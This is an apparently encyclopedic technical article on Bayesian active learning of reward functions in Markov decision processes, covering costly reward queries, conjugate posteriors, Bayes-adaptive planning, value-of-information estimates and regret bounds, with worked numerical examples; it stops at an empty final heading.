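# Bayesian active learning of reward functions in Markov decision processes

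## The problem: acting well when the rewards are unknown and asking costs something

Bayesian active learning of reward functions is a part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trying things and receiving numerical rewards. Here the agent does not know the rewards in advance, and gathering evidence about them has a cost. The agent is Bayesian because it gives each possible state of affairs a probability and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and active because it chooses which evidence to gather. This approach is needed because some rewards are very hard to write down beforehand. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of driving in a busy city and holding a conversation, which people judge by notions such as safety and enjoyment. A person who watches the behaviour can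 supply the rewards as it happens, but somebody has to pay for that person's time.

### Environments, policies and beliefs

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states and a set of actions; a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s; a reward R(s, a), which may be random; and a rule for where the agent starts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its running example. The state covers the customer's features and the contents of the cart, the action is the product the shop suggests next, the transition is the customer's response, and the reward is the profit at check-out. An environment is one complete specification of all these components, so two shops that differ only in the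 profit on a single product are two environments.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, either over an episode of fixed length or over an unlimited future in which a discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks the later rewards. The Q-value ties the immediate reward to the return: Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the best policy, the Q-values satisfy

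Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where R(s, a) now stands for the average reward, the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. An agent that knew these values would take the action with the highest one in each state. The equation also shows how far one unknown reward can spread, since it enters the Q-value of every earlier action from which the best policy may go on to collect it.

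A multi-armed bandit is a Markov decision process with a single state. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines. Each action, or arm, gives a reward drawn from its own unknown distribution, and no choice affects the options available later. Researchers usually score bandit algorithms by their regret, the return lost compared with the best policy for the true reward.

The agent represents its uncertainty as a prior over environments, which gives the probability of each possible environment before the agent has any evidence. After the agent sees some evidence D, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, in which the probability of an environment M is proportional to its prior probability times P(D | M), the chance of seeing D if M were the true environment. Suppose an agent thinks two environments are equally likely, and a certain action gives a reward of 1 with probability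 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and a reward of 0 otherwise. If the agent takes the action and sees a reward of 1, its posterior probability for the first environment is 0.8. If it had received the same reward without seeing it, that probability would have stayed at 0.5.

### Paying to see the reward

That last case is the heart of active reinforcement learning, a variant of reinforcement learning that Krueger and his co-authors first presented at a workshop in 2016. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, define it exactly. To an ordinary Markov decision process they add one number, the query cost c > 0. At each time step t the agent picks a pair (iₜ, aₜ), where aₜ is an ordinary action and iₜ is a bit, either 0 or 1. The action produces a reward rₜ and a next state as usual. If iₜ = 1, the agent sees rₜ and pays c. If iₜ = 0, it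 sees a blank in place of the reward and pays nothing. Its return is

Return = Σ (rₜ − iₜ c).

The reward rₜ counts toward this sum whatever the value of the bit, so not observing a bad reward does not stop it from counting. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent stops seeing rewards, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still have given the same rewards if present.

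The agent sees the next state for free, so it can learn the transitions without paying for queries. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) treats the neighbouring problem in which the agent pays to observe the state. Krueger and colleagues note that the best plan is sometimes to learn the transitions first and aim the queries afterwards. Their version of the problem also assumes, for simplicity, that the reward arrives without delay and that the agent can ask only about its current state and action, never about past or imagined ones. The constant c is an idealisation too, because a human judge who must answer at once has to be on call, which is itself expensive.

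### When asking is worth it

Schulze and Evans motivate the problem with a medical trial that compares two cheap treatments. Having doctors evaluate whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 for each additional patient, and after 200 patients the difference in average result is tiny. A standard bandit algorithm can't determine whether continuing the trial is worth the money, because it uses only the estimated difference between the treatments and ignores the cost of evaluation. Suppose the better treatment is worth £20 more per patient and doctors have 1,000 patients still to treat. Choosing the wrong treatment would then lose £20,000, which would pay for only four more evaluations. Four more are unlikely to show which treatment is better when 200 have not, so the trial should probably stop.

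The problem is easy at the extremes of c. If c is very large relative to the returns at stake, the agent should never ask and instead act on its prior. If c is close to zero, it can ask every time and run any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

In between, the agent has to weigh an immediate loss of reward against the chance of making better choices later. Taking an action and observing its reward always yields exactly c less at that step than taking the same action without observing. A single observation rarely changes which arm appears best, so the agent may have to estimate the value of a whole series of queries before making the first.

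The cost of learning which option is better depends on how close the options are. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph et al., 2023) considers two arms whose average rewards differ by a gap Δ, with a cost c for each observation. Because sampling noise shrinks slowly, telling the arms apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations and costs about c/Δ². Committing blindly to the wrong arm for T rounds loses ΔT, which is more than the cost of observing unless the gap is narrow enough. The two losses are equal when Δ³ = c/T, where each is c^(1/3) T^(2/3). The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid regret of this order in the worst case.

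When observations are free, the worst-case regret grows only as the square root of T. Ignoring constants, the regret over 10,000 rounds is then 100, compared with about 464 when each observation has a cost of c = 1.

In a bandit problem, the best strategy is to query rewards for a while and then stop for good. An agent that doesn't query learns nothing, so in the next round it has the same evidence and fewer rounds left in which to use it. If a query was not worth its cost c before, it is not worth c now. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove a version of this for arms with different query costs. For every policy there is another, with no greater expected regret, that makes all its queries first and then repeats a single action to the end. The argument fails when there are several states. An agent may be right not to query in one state and to query in the next, because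 learning the second state's reward may help it choose actions when learning the first's would not.

### Late Fork and Early Fork

Schulze and Evans built two small environments around this point and also used them to test a tree-search algorithm. Both are deterministic. The agent knows where every action leads but none of the rewards, and only one state, the fork, offers a choice between two actions. Late Fork is a corridor of states 0 to N, with the fork at state N. Early Fork has its fork at state 0, so the agent chooses immediately and then follows that branch.

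In Late Fork with N = 2, an episode yields r₀ + r₁ + x if the agent turns one way at the end and r₀ + r₁ + y if it turns the other way. The returns of the two policies differ by x − y, because the corridor rewards r₀ and r₁ cancel, however large they are. The agent should therefore query only at the fork.

If the fork is instead at the start and each branch has three steps, the agent compares x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with y₁ + y₂ + y₃, and no terms cancel. Each of the six rewards enters the Q-value of one of the two actions at state 0, so the agent has reason to ask about all of them.

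An agent that queries indiscriminately performs tolerably in Early Fork but wastes return in Late Fork. With N = 4, Late Fork has four corridor rewards and two at the fork. At the query cost used in Schulze and Evans's experiments, c = 0.5, querying each reward once uses up 3 units of return, 2 of which are wasted on the corridor. No policy can earn more than 1 per episode in these environments, so the wasted queries cancel out the return from two perfect episodes.

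The corridor steps are unavoidable state-actions, meaning that every policy passes through them equally often, so their rewards cannot affect which policy is best. Krueger and colleagues give the starting board in chess as an example, since each game visits it exactly once. The general reason follows from a formula in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021), which expresses a policy's expected return as a sum over states of each state's reward times its expected (discounted) number of visits. When one policy's sum is subtracted from another's, any state that both visit equally often drops out. A state that every policy reaches can still affect which policy is best if some policies visit it once and others twice.

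The rule that unavoidable rewards are never worth a query assumes that the rewards are independent under the agent's prior. If the agent instead believes that the corridor floor and the floor beyond one side of the fork are made of the same material, and that the material determines the reward, then a query in the corridor also provides evidence about the fork and can be worth making.

### Learning the reward and learning what to do

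An agent trying to learn the reward function would treat all the rewards in Late Fork alike, since each is equally unknown, while an agent trying to act well would ignore most of them. Lindner and colleagues show the same difference with a robot that collects food for a person in a small grid. The robot has four moves, does not know the person's tastes, and can ask for a rating of any of four foods. Only two routes could plausibly be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither picks up the pear, so the choice depends on the apple and the corn. A method that aims to learn the reward uniformly well asks about all four foods, but those two ratings are enough to choose the route. A good agent can leave out even more than the forks suggest, because it can ignore rewards like the pear, which is avoidable but on neither plausible route.

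Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) distinguish two objectives in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under the reward-learning objective, the agent tries to minimize its final uncertainty about the reward, measured by the entropy of its posterior. Under the apprenticeship-learning objective, it tries to end with a policy that performs well. Learning more about the reward often improves the policy too. But once the agent knows that one action in a state is worse than another, it can avoid the worse action without knowing how much worse it is, and further queries about the difference serve only the reward-learning objective.

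Sometimes researchers want to know the reward function itself. Bajgar and colleagues mention studies of what motivates mice in a maze and of drivers' preferences. Learning the reward function can also be useful in practice, because policies tend to transfer badly between environments and a reward function can transfer better. If a side door were added halfway along the corridor of Late Fork, the agent could avoid the rewards farther along the corridor, but an agent that had asked only about the fork would have only its prior to estimate them. Active reinforcement learning as defined above, however, assumes a fixed environment and scores the agent only on return, so in that setting knowledge of the reward is valuable only if it improves the agent's actions.

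### Kinds of query, and who pays

A query can take three forms. An observed reward is a number, possibly noisy, for an action the agent has just taken. A demonstration is a stretch of expert behaviour from which the agent infers what the expert values. A comparison is a person's judgement of which of two behaviours is better. According to Bajgar and colleagues, a comparison generally carries less information than a demonstration but is useful when the task is hard for people to demonstrate well.

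All three commonly rely on human labour, so c represents a real expense. Tucker and colleagues give the example of chatbots, which must answer immediately even though only a human assessor can establish how good an answer was. Schur and colleagues observe that a short factual reply is easy to check, while a long mathematical derivation or a legal argument may need an expert. For the comparisons used in training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of a single piece of human preference data at about one dollar or more as of 2026, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) uses an estimate of 1.30 dollars per sample.

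Feedback from an AI model costs less than a cent according to the first of these accounts, which seems to bring c close to zero, but the same source's rule of thumb is that such data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more answers does not average out the bias. *Human or Synthetic?* compared human and synthetic data at equal spending. Synthetic data did better at small budgets, and as budgets grew, human data caught up on helpfulness but not on summarisation.

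## Keeping a posterior over rewards and transitions

There are infinitely many possible environments, since the chance that an action pays off, for example, can be any number between 0 and 1. An agent therefore cannot store its belief as a list of environments and their probabilities. In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre make the belief manageable by assuming parameter independence, which means that learning about the reward or the transitions of one state-action pair gives no information about any other reward or transition distribution. The prior is then a product of small distributions, one for the reward and one for the next state of each state-action pair. The posterior keeps this form after any number of steps, so each observation changes only the distribution it bears on.

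Maintaining these distributions takes about as much computation as maintaining a single best estimate of each unknown. The best estimate alone is not enough because an agent that must limit its queries needs to track how much it has left to learn. An estimate of 0.75 leaves far more to learn after one query than after a hundred.

### Updating by counting

When a reward is either 0 or 1, the agent has to learn the probability p of a 1. The usual prior over p is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1−p)^(β−1) and whose mean is α/(α+β). By Bayes' rule, seeing a 1 multiplies the density by p, which raises α by one, and seeing a 0 multiplies it by 1−p, which raises β by one. Statisticians call such a prior conjugate because the posterior belongs to the same family, so updating it only means changing a few stored numbers.

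Schulze and Evans gave their agents a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for each reward, which has mean 0.5 and puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. After one success, the posterior is Beta(1.5, 0.5), with mean 0.75.

A designer who knows more can start with larger numbers, which act like imagined earlier observations. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues suggest choosing them to match an expert's estimate and its uncertainty. If the expert puts p at 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the matching prior is Beta(14, 6), and one success raises its mean only from 0.70 to 0.71.

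For real-valued rewards, the usual belief about the average reward is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. If the noise in each observation is also normal, with known variance σ², the posterior after n observations is normal again:

posterior variance = 1 / (1/v + n/σ²)

posterior mean = posterior variance × (m/v + sum of observed rewards/σ²)

Krueger and colleagues use a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and fix the noise variance at 1. If their agent queries an action twice and sees rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 and the posterior mean is 1.4/3 = 0.467. The plain average of the observations is 0.7, and the prior lowers it exactly as a third observation of 0 would. The variance falls by the same amount whatever rewards the agent observes, so the agent knows before a query how much it will reduce its uncertainty, whereas with a Beta belief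 the reduction depends on the observed reward.

When the noise variance is unknown, the agent also needs a prior over it. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues warn that a uniform prior on the standard deviation can make the posterior collapse towards zero noise. They describe an alternative prior that peaks at a value the designer chooses.

The agent models the transitions from each state-action pair with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes. It stores one number for each possible next state and adds 1 to the number for the state it reaches. Its estimate of each transition probability is that state's number divided by the total. With three possible next states and a starting value of 0.5 for each, each estimate is 1/3. After one transition to the second state, the numbers are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the estimates are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

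The Dirichlet learns slowly when there are many states but each action can lead to only a few of them. With 1,000 states whose parameters each start at 0.5, an agent that has seen the same next state 100 times in a row still gives it a probability of only 100.5/600, about 17%. For such cases, Dearden and colleagues recommend a sparse prior, which assumes that the outcomes come from some small subset of the states but reserves some probability for a state the agent has not yet reached. A Dirichlet whose parameters all exceed 1 also has a single peak, so it cannot represent an expert's belief that a door opens either about 20% or about 80% of the time, though a weighted mixture of Dirichlets can.

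### What an unqueried step teaches

In Schulze and Evans's setup, an agent that acts without querying observes a special symbol, the null reward, and does not update its reward belief. This follows from Bayes' rule. The agent would observe the null reward with certainty in every possible environment, so the observation is not evidence for any of them over the others. The agent still sees the next state and updates its transition belief as usual.

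Suppose an action leads to either a left or a right room, and the agent starts with Beta(0.5, 0.5) beliefs about both the reward and the chance of reaching the left room. It takes the action four times and pays for two of the rewards:

| Visit | Query? | Reward seen | Room reached | Mean reward afterwards | Probability of left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | left | 0.75 | 0.75 |
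| 2 | no | blank | left | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | no | blank | right | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | left | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A program that recorded the blanks as zeros would have lowered the mean reward to 0.5 after the second visit and 0.375 after the third, although the agent learned nothing about the reward on either visit.

The reward column stays the same on the unqueried visits only because the reward and transition beliefs are independent. If the agent believed that actions leading to the left room tend to have high rewards, each arrival there would give it evidence about the reward without a query.

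### Letting one query inform many states

If the prior treats rewards as independent, the agent has to query each reward it wants to know separately, at a cost of c per query. A prior that links the rewards lets it generalise. The simplest link is parameter tying, in which the designer groups the states by hand and gives each group one shared unknown parameter, so that a query anywhere in a group informs the whole group. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that groups coarser than is correct can still be preferable, because they leave the agent fewer parameters to estimate, although they introduce some bias.

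Shared features link the rewards of different states more loosely. The designer describes each state by a few measured features, such as steepness and gravel cover, and models its reward as a weighted sum of them. The agent keeps a joint normal belief over the weights. A query about a steep gravel path changes the estimated weights of steepness and gravel cover, which changes the estimated reward of every state that has either feature.

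A Gaussian process dispenses with the list of features. It treats the rewards of any set of states as jointly normal, and a function k(s, s′), the kernel, gives the covariance between the rewards of two states. If the prior means are 0 and the agent sees a reward y at state s₁, with noise variance σ², its belief about the reward at any state s becomes

mean = k(s, s₁) y / (k(s₁, s₁) + σ²)

variance = k(s, s) − k(s, s₁)² / (k(s₁, s₁) + σ²).

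Suppose the states form a corridor, each reward has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance between rewards halves with every step of distance. With noise variance σ² = 1, observing a reward of 0.8 raises the estimate to 0.4 at the queried state, 0.2 at its neighbour and 0.1 two steps away. The variances at these states fall from 1 to 0.5, 0.875 and about 0.97. The agent therefore learns something about every state in the corridor from one query, but little about the distant ones.

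Modeling rewards as correlated takes more computation, since the agent can no longer update each reward separately. An exact Gaussian process update involves inverting a matrix with one row per observation. With shared features, the matrix needs only one row per feature, which takes less computation once observations outnumber features. A badly chosen kernel also makes the reward estimates less accurate, because each observation changes the estimates for states whose rewards are unrelated to it.

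### Planning on the average reward

An agent with a posterior still has to choose a policy. If it knows the transitions and will learn nothing more about the rewards, it can replace each unknown reward with its posterior mean and solve the resulting Markov decision process. Krueger and colleagues do this when they estimate the value of knowing a reward, comparing policies that are each optimal in what they call an agent's expected environment.

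When the transitions are known, planning with the posterior mean rewards ranks policies exactly as averaging their returns over the posterior would, even when the rewards are correlated. This is because a policy's expected return is linear in the rewards. It equals Σ d(s, a) R(s, a), where d(s, a) is the policy's expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. Known transitions fix every d(s, a), so averaging over the posterior gives Σ d(s, a) E[R(s, a)], which is the policy's return under the mean rewards. For example, an agent choosing for the last time between a sure 0.6 and an action whose reward has a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution should take the 0.6, because the other action's mean reward is only 0.5, although that action is better with probability 0.44.

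The same shortcut can fail when transitions are unknown. The probability of a path is a product of transition probabilities, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Suppose a machine pays 1 for each press, up to three presses. After each press it keeps working with probability p, and the agent thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The expected return is 1 + p + p², which is 1.11 if p = 0.1 and 2.71 if p = 0.9, an average of 1.91. Planning with the mean p = 0.5 gives 1.75. If offered 1.8 instead of using the machine, an agent that plans with the mean would accept and receive 0.11 less on average.

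The error arises because both presses depend on the same unknown p. If the second press were on a different machine with its own independent probability, multiplying the averages would give the correct result. The mean transition model therefore avoids this error when transition beliefs are independent across state-action pairs and no episode can visit the same pair twice.

### Turning learning into planning

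An agent that plans with the average model also never makes a query. It treats its belief as fixed while it plans, so a query can only lower its planned return by c. In *Active Learning of MDP Models*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues describe an algorithm that repeatedly solves the average model, takes one action and updates the belief. They note that it is not guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy, even though it learns from each step, because it plans without accounting for what it will learn.

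The remedy is to make the belief part of the state. The result is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and Schulze and Evans show how to build one for active reinforcement learning:

1. Each state is a pair (s, b), where s is the physical state and b is the current belief. With conjugate priors, b is a table of numbers.
2. Each action is a pair (i, a), as in the original problem, so every ordinary action appears once with a query and once without.
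3. The agent's current belief gives the probabilities of the next physical state and, if it queries, of the reward it will see. Bayes' rule then fixes the next belief exactly. After a null reward, only the transition part of the belief changes.
4. The immediate reward is the mean of R(s, a) under b, minus c if the agent queries.

When the belief about an action's reward is Beta(0.5, 0.5), taking the action and querying its reward yields 0.5 − c on average and changes the belief to Beta(1.5, 0.5) or Beta(0.5, 1.5), each with probability 0.5. Taking the action without querying yields 0.5 on average and leaves the belief unchanged.

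Nothing in the new process is unknown, so its optimal policy solves the ordinary equation for the best Q-values, with beliefs included in the states. The policy queries exactly when the expected improvement in later choices outweighs the penalty for querying. The new process also gives the correct probability that the machine survives two presses. The machine survives the first press with probability 0.5. A machine that survives is probably a good one, so its chance of surviving the second press rises to 0.82. The probability of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, which is the average of p².

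### How large the new process is

In a bandit with K yes/no arms, the belief consists of the numbers of successes and failures seen on each arm. These 2K counts each lie between 0 and the horizon n, the total number of rounds. Krueger and colleagues give both the number of belief states and the time to solve the process exactly as of order n^(2K).

Schulze and Evans ran experiments with two arms and 40 rounds, for which n^(2K) is 40⁴, or 2.56 million. The exact number of combinations is 135,751, because the four counts together cannot exceed 40, and a computer handles that many easily. Krueger and colleagues also ran a bandit with six arms and 10,000 rounds, for which n^(2K) is 10⁴⁸. Removing the impossible combinations still leaves about 2 × 10³⁹.

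In ordinary bandits with discounted rewards, the agent can avoid this growth. Gittins published a theorem in 1979 that lets the agent calculate one number for each arm separately and pull the arm with the highest number. Krueger and colleagues point out that no such rule can be optimal once observations cost money, because the choice between two arms can then depend on the value of a third.

The process grows even faster with several states and unknown transitions. If any state can follow any other, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the number of reachable states after t steps as |S|^t, where |S| is the number of physical states. Queries increase the number further. In an environment with five states, three actions and yes/no rewards, a step has 15 possible combinations of action and outcome without a query and 30 with one. Ten steps allow 45¹⁰ histories, about 3 × 10¹⁶, although some lead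 to the same belief. With normally distributed rewards the number is infinite, because a posterior mean can be any real number. Practical algorithms therefore approximate the solution, for instance by searching a tree of simulated futures. When the evidence, such as a demonstration, has no conjugate prior, they need sampling methods even to represent the belief.

### When the prior is wrong

Even an exact solution would be optimal only on average over the prior. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues say that the optimality claim assumes an accurate prior and exact computation, both of which are rare in practice. Schulze and Evans tested their agent on 25 random environments drawn from the same prior the agent used, so its prior was accurate. This is a fair test of the algorithm, but it doesn't show how well the agent performs when its prior is wrong.

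The worst mistake in a prior is to give the true environment zero probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood of each new observation and never raises it. Evidence corrects smaller errors, but the agent incurs more regret in the meantime. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a result by Liu and Li for posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one environment from its posterior and acts optimally in it. With two arms and two candidate environments, where the true one has prior probability q, regret over T rounds is of order √(T/q) when q is small and √((1−q)T) when q is large. Ignoring constants, regret over 10,000 rounds is 1,000 for q = 0.01 and 10 for q = 0.99.

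The agents in that result observe every reward without having to query it. In active reinforcement learning, a wrong prior can go uncorrected because it also affects whether the agent queries. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.6 and another gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, but the agent's prior for the second is Beta(9, 1), so it expects 0.9. It takes the second action. Its estimate would fall below 0.6 only after at least six failures in a row, which it gives a probability of 1 in 5,005. Unless the query penalty is very small or the horizon very long, the agent never queries, and it loses 0.4 per round on average. An ordinary learner with the same prior would observe the failures and soon switch.

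Optimism in the form of a wide prior, which makes large rewards plausible, can also lead an agent to make too many queries. Suppose one action is known to give a reward of 0 and the agent's belief about the other action's reward is normal with mean 0. The agent expects to gain about 0.40 per step from learning that reward exactly if the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.04 if it is 0.1. If the true rewards are all on the smaller scale, the wide prior leads the agent to make queries that are worth only a tenth of what it expects.

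Krueger and colleagues tested a chain of ten states with a reward only at the far end, using a standard normal prior that they describe as somewhat optimistic for their environments. When the query cost was high, never querying did remarkably well on the chain, which they attribute to both the difficulty of the task and the optimism of the prior. It is therefore hard to know how well never querying would do with a more accurate prior.

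## When a reward observation is worth its cost

An agent that cannot solve the Bayes-adaptive MDP exactly can still estimate an observation's value of information, which is the expected gain in return from acting with the observation instead of without it. All of that gain comes from changed choices, so an observation that could not change the agent's actions has no value.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish two versions of the value of information. The expected value of perfect information is the gain from learning an action's average reward exactly. The expected value of sample information is the gain from seeing a finite number of noisy rewards. An optimal agent would compare the value of sample information with the query cost, because it can only observe samples. The value of perfect information is often easier to calculate, and it is never smaller, since an agent that knew the average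 exactly could simulate the samples itself.

### One observation worth nothing, two worth something

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.6 for certain. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability p and 0 otherwise, and the agent's belief about p is Beta(2, 2), with mean 0.5. Without more evidence, the agent chooses A. *Selecting Computations* (2012) analyses a problem with the same structure, with one arm of known value, one yes/no arm and a cost c per sample, although the samples there can be simulations that a program runs before choosing.

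One success from B raises its estimated mean to 0.6, which only ties with A, and one failure lowers it to 0.4. Either way, the agent can do no better than keep taking A, so observing one reward from B has no value.

Two successes in a row have probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and raise the mean to 2/3. The agent then switches to B and gains 0.067 per trial. Every other outcome leaves it with A. Two observations are therefore worth 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.02 for each trial that remains. With perfect information the agent would take B whenever p is above 0.6, and the gain per trial would be

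∫ (p − 0.6) · 6p(1 − p) dp = 0.0512, with p running from 0.6 to 1.

Now let c = 0.5. The first query costs 0.6, which is c plus the 0.1 that the agent gives up by taking B instead of A. The agent should query again only after a success, which happens half the time, and the second query then costs 0.5 because B's expected reward now equals A's. The expected cost of the plan is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85. The plan gains 0.02 per further trial, so it breaks even after about 43 trials and earns a net of about 19 over 1,000. An agent that reasons one step ahead never queries, however many trials remain, because it compares a cost of 0.6 with a value of zero.

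The value of perfect information, by contrast, overestimates the value of querying. It shows that no plan can be worth its cost with fewer than 12 trials left, since 11 × 0.0512 is less than the cost of one query, but it cannot show that a plan is worth its cost with 12. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) derives a learning algorithm from the fact that the true value of information lies between the one-step value and the value of perfect information.

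The second observation here is worth more than the first, whereas economists and statisticians usually expect diminishing returns. Frazier and Powell (2010) show in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* that an experimenter with a fixed number of measurements, looking for the best of many alternatives that seem identical beforehand, often does better to ignore some of them completely than to spread the measurements evenly. The same thing happens here if the agent has two arms like B and can make two queries. One query on each arm is worth nothing, because neither arm's expected reward can rise above 0.6, while two queries on the same arm are worth 0.02 per trial.

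### The value of one reward in a larger environment

With several states, Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of knowing the reward R(s, a) by comparing two imaginary agents:

VOI = E[V_M(π_inf) − V_M(π_ign)].

The expectation is over environments M, weighted by the agent's current belief. V_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in M over one episode. The ignorant agent's policy, π_ign, is the best one for its expected environment. The informed agent's policy, π_inf, is the best one once it also knows the value of R(s, a) in M. In practice, the agent averages over sampled environments instead of all of them.

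Krueger and colleagues give two ways to choose the ignorant and informed agents. In greedy VOI, the ignorant agent has the actual agent's current beliefs, and the informed agent also knows R(s, a). In omniscient VOI, the informed agent knows every reward, and the ignorant agent knows every reward except R(s, a), for which it uses the actual agent's belief.

Greedy and omniscient value of information (VOI) can differ sharply. Suppose one route has a known return of 1.6 and another passes two unknown rewards, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning that the first reward is 1 raises the second route's expected return only to 1.5, still below 1.6. Greedy VOI is therefore zero for both rewards, and an agent using it never observes either one. Omniscient VOI is the value of learning one reward when the other is already known. The other reward is 1 half the time, and then learning the first gives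 a half chance of gaining 0.4, so each reward has an omniscient VOI of 0.1. Knowing both rewards is also worth 0.1, so adding their omniscient VOIs would count the same gain twice.

Omniscient VOI can also be lower than greedy VOI. Suppose two actions each independently pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a third pays 0.6. Greedy VOI for either unknown reward is 0.2. Omniscient VOI is 0.1, because half the time the ignorant agent already knows that the other action pays 1, so the observation can't improve its choice.

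To turn the estimate into a number of queries, Krueger and colleagues use the rule

N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c.

N(s, a) is the number of times to query the state-action pair (s, a), E is the number of episodes remaining, c is the query cost, and k is a parameter that controls how readily the agent queries. The product E · VOI, where VOI is the value of information, is the most that perfect knowledge of the reward could add to the agent's return over the remaining episodes. Under independent beliefs, an unavoidable state-action pair has a VOI of zero, so the agent never queries it.

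That makes k = 1 a generous choice, because the N queries then cost as much as perfect knowledge would be worth, and an agent that made all of them could at best break even. Krueger and colleagues used k = 1. On their ten-state chain, the VOI agents earned higher returns than the competing algorithms but made so many queries that they did worse overall after query costs. The researchers suggest that a smaller k might help.

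Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has other weaknesses, which a smaller k would not remove. It assumes perfect information, but the agent can get only samples. In the example with arms A and B, if each trial counts as an episode and 10 trials remain, the rule gives 10 × 0.0512 / 0.5, or about one query of B, even though one query is worth nothing. The rule also ignores the return lost in reaching the state. If an attempt to reach it succeeds one time in ten and each attempt gives up 0.2 of return, a query costs 2.5 on average, not 0.5.

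### Query first, then stop

Bandits are simpler because the agent can query any arm without travelling to it and can make all its queries first. Schur and colleagues prove that this order is no worse by rearranging the rounds of an arbitrary policy. The new policy runs a simulated copy of the old one. When the copy queries an arm, the new policy makes that query for real. When the copy takes an arm without querying, the new policy only records the arm. The copy still has all the information the old policy would have had, because an unqueried round reveals nothing and the arms do not change over time.

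Once the queries are finished, the new policy picks one of the noted arms at random and plays it in every remaining round. Its expected loss per round equals the old policy's average loss over its unqueried rounds, so the two policies have the same expected regret. A bandit agent therefore only has to decide which arm to query next and when to stop querying.

No index that scores each arm separately, as Gittins's does, can determine the first decision in the following case. There are 1,000 rounds left, a query costs c = 50, and each arm always pays the same amount, so one query reveals its value. The first arm pays 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The second pays 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. The third pays an amount the agent already knows.

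If the third arm yields 0, the agent should query the long shot. The steady arm averages 0.7, so finding a 1 would gain 0.3 per round, and the query is worth 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 60. Querying only the steady arm would not change the agent's choice, since even at 0.5 that arm beats the other two on average. If the third arm yields 0.7 instead, the agent should query the steady arm first. The result now determines whether the agent chooses the steady arm or the third, so the query is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 100. Both choices are still best if the agent can make a second query. The long shot and the steady arm are the same in both cases, so a score computed for each of them separately cannot rank the two queries correctly in both.

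### Why the worst case is worse than in an ordinary bandit

Deciding when to stop observing is hardest when two arms have similar average rewards. In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse arm loses only the gap Δ between the averages, so the roughly 1/Δ² pulls needed to tell the arms apart lose about 1/Δ in total. Committing to the wrong arm loses ΔT, and setting the two losses equal gives regret of order √T. When the agent pays for each observation, the price of a test no longer shrinks with the gap, so the worst-case regret grows as T^(2/3).

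Krueger and colleagues place this result within the theory of partial monitoring, which covers problems where the feedback may not reveal the reward. Problems with only two possible outcomes fall into four classes. Worst-case regret is 0 in the trivial class and grows as T^(1/2) in the easy class, T^(2/3) in the hard class and T in the hopeless class. Ordinary bandits belong to the easy class, and bandits with paid observations belong to the hard class.

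That classification doesn't account for the size of c. Tucker and colleagues do so with a problem in which one slightly biased coin is hidden among many fair ones. The biased coin's average reward is (1 + ε)/2, with ε = (c/T)^(1/3), and the others average 1/2. After m observations, the probability of any event differs by at most ε√m from its probability if all the coins were fair. The agent therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² observations to find the biased coin, at a total cost of about c^(1/3) T^(2/3). If it makes far fewer, it will probably miss the coin and lose ε/2 in most rounds, for a total loss of the same order.

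This bound covers the worst case, where the gap is the one that produces the most regret for the given c and T. Schur and colleagues show that when the gaps stay fixed as T grows, regret need grow only with the logarithm of T. Each inferior arm with gap Δ contributes in proportion to (Δ + c)/Δ². For a gap of 0.1, this is 10 when observations are free and 110 when c = 1. The best arm also contributes, because the agent has to observe its rewards, at cost c each, to confirm that it is the best.

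### Looking several queries ahead

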